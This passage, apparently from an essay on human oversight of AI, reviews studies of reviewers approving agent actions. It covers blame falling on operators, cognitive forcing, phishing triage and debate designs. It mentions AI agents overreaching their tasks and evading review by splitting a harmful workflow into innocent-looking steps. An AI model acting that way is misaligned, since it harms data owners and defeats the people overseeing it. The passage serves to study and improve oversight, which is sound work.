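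Green's argument also undermines the case for replacing human review. If officials don't trust an algorithm to work without a reviewer, and the reviewer can't correct it, removing the reviewer leaves the public with the same untrusted algorithm. Green concludes that the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Green may generalise too far from studies in which people had little information or time. Green acknowledges the result from Allegheny County but cites evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. Without oversight rules, some governments might adopt the same algorithms with no reviewers.

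Rather than simply abandon human oversight, Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing and get approval through a public review before using it. The justification would have to include evidence that the agency's form of oversight works, and seeded-error tests could supply some of that evidence. The proposal would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and it relies on the public having the time and expertise to question the agency's claims.

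### Blame without control

Keeping a reviewer so that someone is answerable can be unfair to the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car was off while that software drove. But the local police chief suggested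 early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false face match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) raises the same concern about medicine, where a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may bear all the liability.

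Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. Elish accepts that the plant's operators made the accident worse, and there were questions about whether the Uber driver had been looking at a phone. Blame also doesn't always fall on the nearest person. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Elish also studied public perceptions of blame, which can differ from legal liability.

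People can still be blamed for an AI's actions after they stop approving each one. The Gusto engineer who lets the automated check handle most commands told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Such users may have less control than before but just as much responsibility, because they no longer see the actions in advance. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* suggests asking whether the person could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. An employer can ask this before anything goes wrong and, if the answer is no, make a manager responsible.

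### Fewer and larger decisions

An organisation that keeps its reviewers can try to make them better at catching errors. One common proposal is to ask them for fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans.

Yan tried to reduce prompts by having some participants set general rules in advance. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who judged every action. Setting the rules also took time, so the total time saved was small and could be due to chance. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Still, the result doesn't suggest that seeing fewer prompts is enough to make people more careful.

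Giving reviewers better information has stronger support. An agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless, such as opening a customer list and later emailing a file to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much information prompts gave people.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
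|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| With a log of events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| With the same facts in the new design | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the further gain from the new design could be due to chance. People got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones: their *d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the new design. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, then at the same rates people would stop about 31 more unsafe requests and refuse nearly 580 more legitimate ones per 10,000 requests. That trade-off may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for file edits.

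### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another repair makes reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to remove, and chose a replacement. In the first design, they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

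| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

Forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much better on those meals without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost about as many right answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing designs. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time, the same rates would have made overall accuracy about four points lower with forcing designs than with explanations.

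The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first. They mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a firm that chose a review screen by its users' ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

Later results are mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people compared faces and, in one version, saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer. When the advice was wrong, it contradicted them in 74% of cases, and they switched to the wrong answer in 16% of those. When it was right, it contradicted them in 11% of cases, and they switched to the correct answer in 59% of those. People therefore gave up a correct answer in about 12% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and corrected a mistake in about 6% of the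 cases where it was right. At those rates, the advice helps only if the AI is wrong less than about a third of the time. Overall performance did not differ significantly between ways of presenting the advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. When the AI for heart sounds failed completely, the physicians who had judged first did worse than the others.

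Some studies of this repair can't show whether it helps people catch errors. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes an experiment with two well-known brain-teasers in which ChatGPT's answers were always accurate, so participants had no ChatGPT errors to catch. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people's distrust of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a judgement first. A clinic might adopt the practice for that reason, but the study didn't measure the doctors' mistakes.

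### AI that sorts cases for people

An AI can also decide which cases a person sees. Bono (2025) tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* with 167 security analysts who judged whether emails reported by staff were malicious. The agent sends an analyst the emails it considers malicious and closes the rest without human review. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

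Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, and scored 77% higher on a combined measure of accuracy. For both figures, Bono assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. If it instead catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of those it flags, the gain in accuracy falls to 48%. About 80% of the gain in speed came from analysts not having to read the emails the agent had cleared.

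To see how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes, Bono planted false verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. The data are consistent with Bono's claim that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, but analysts clearly deferred to the agent when it called an email harmless.

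Bono infers that people gain little by checking the emails the agent has cleared. Suppose 120 of 1,000 emails are malicious and the agent performs at the 80% level. It will clear 880 emails, 24 of them malicious. At the trial's rates, analysts who read all 880 would catch about 13 of the 24 and raise about 120 false alarms. The trial gave analysts four points for spotting a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless one. By that scoring, the extra reading isn't worthwhile. But a bank that could lose millions through a single email might weigh a miss far more heavily. It could also read a random sample of cleared emails to estimate how many threats the agent misses.

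Sorting doesn't guarantee that people will judge the remaining cases well. One group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that the model had flagged. Seven of the ten were overreach, and the group approved 46% of those, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who judged all 18 actions.

### Opposing arguments and better jobs

Another possible repair is to have a second AI agent argue against the first one's recommendation. The second agent might point out a fact that the first left out, but it could also talk the reviewer out of a correct approval, especially if it could argue persuasively for whichever side it was assigned. There is little direct evidence on whether opposing agents would help reviewers catch errors in everyday work.

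*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment on related designs in which people judged whether a text contained a certain theme. Some saw an AI's recommendation, some saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers separately measured sensitivity (how well people told texts with the theme from texts without it) and the criterion (how readily they said the theme was present). The same measures would show whether opposing arguments help people tell good outputs from bad ones or only make them reject more of both.

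Support for redesigning the reviewer's job comes mainly from what reviewers say. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, work that made a real contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI.

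The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological theory of good work to produce twelve design considerations. The advice is plausible because bored or confused people are unlikely to check well, and an employer may owe its staff decent work even if review doesn't improve. But participants in the meal experiment preferred designs that made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. An employer could test whether a better job leads to better review by planting the same errors in the AI outputs that two similar teams check and redesigning only one team's job.
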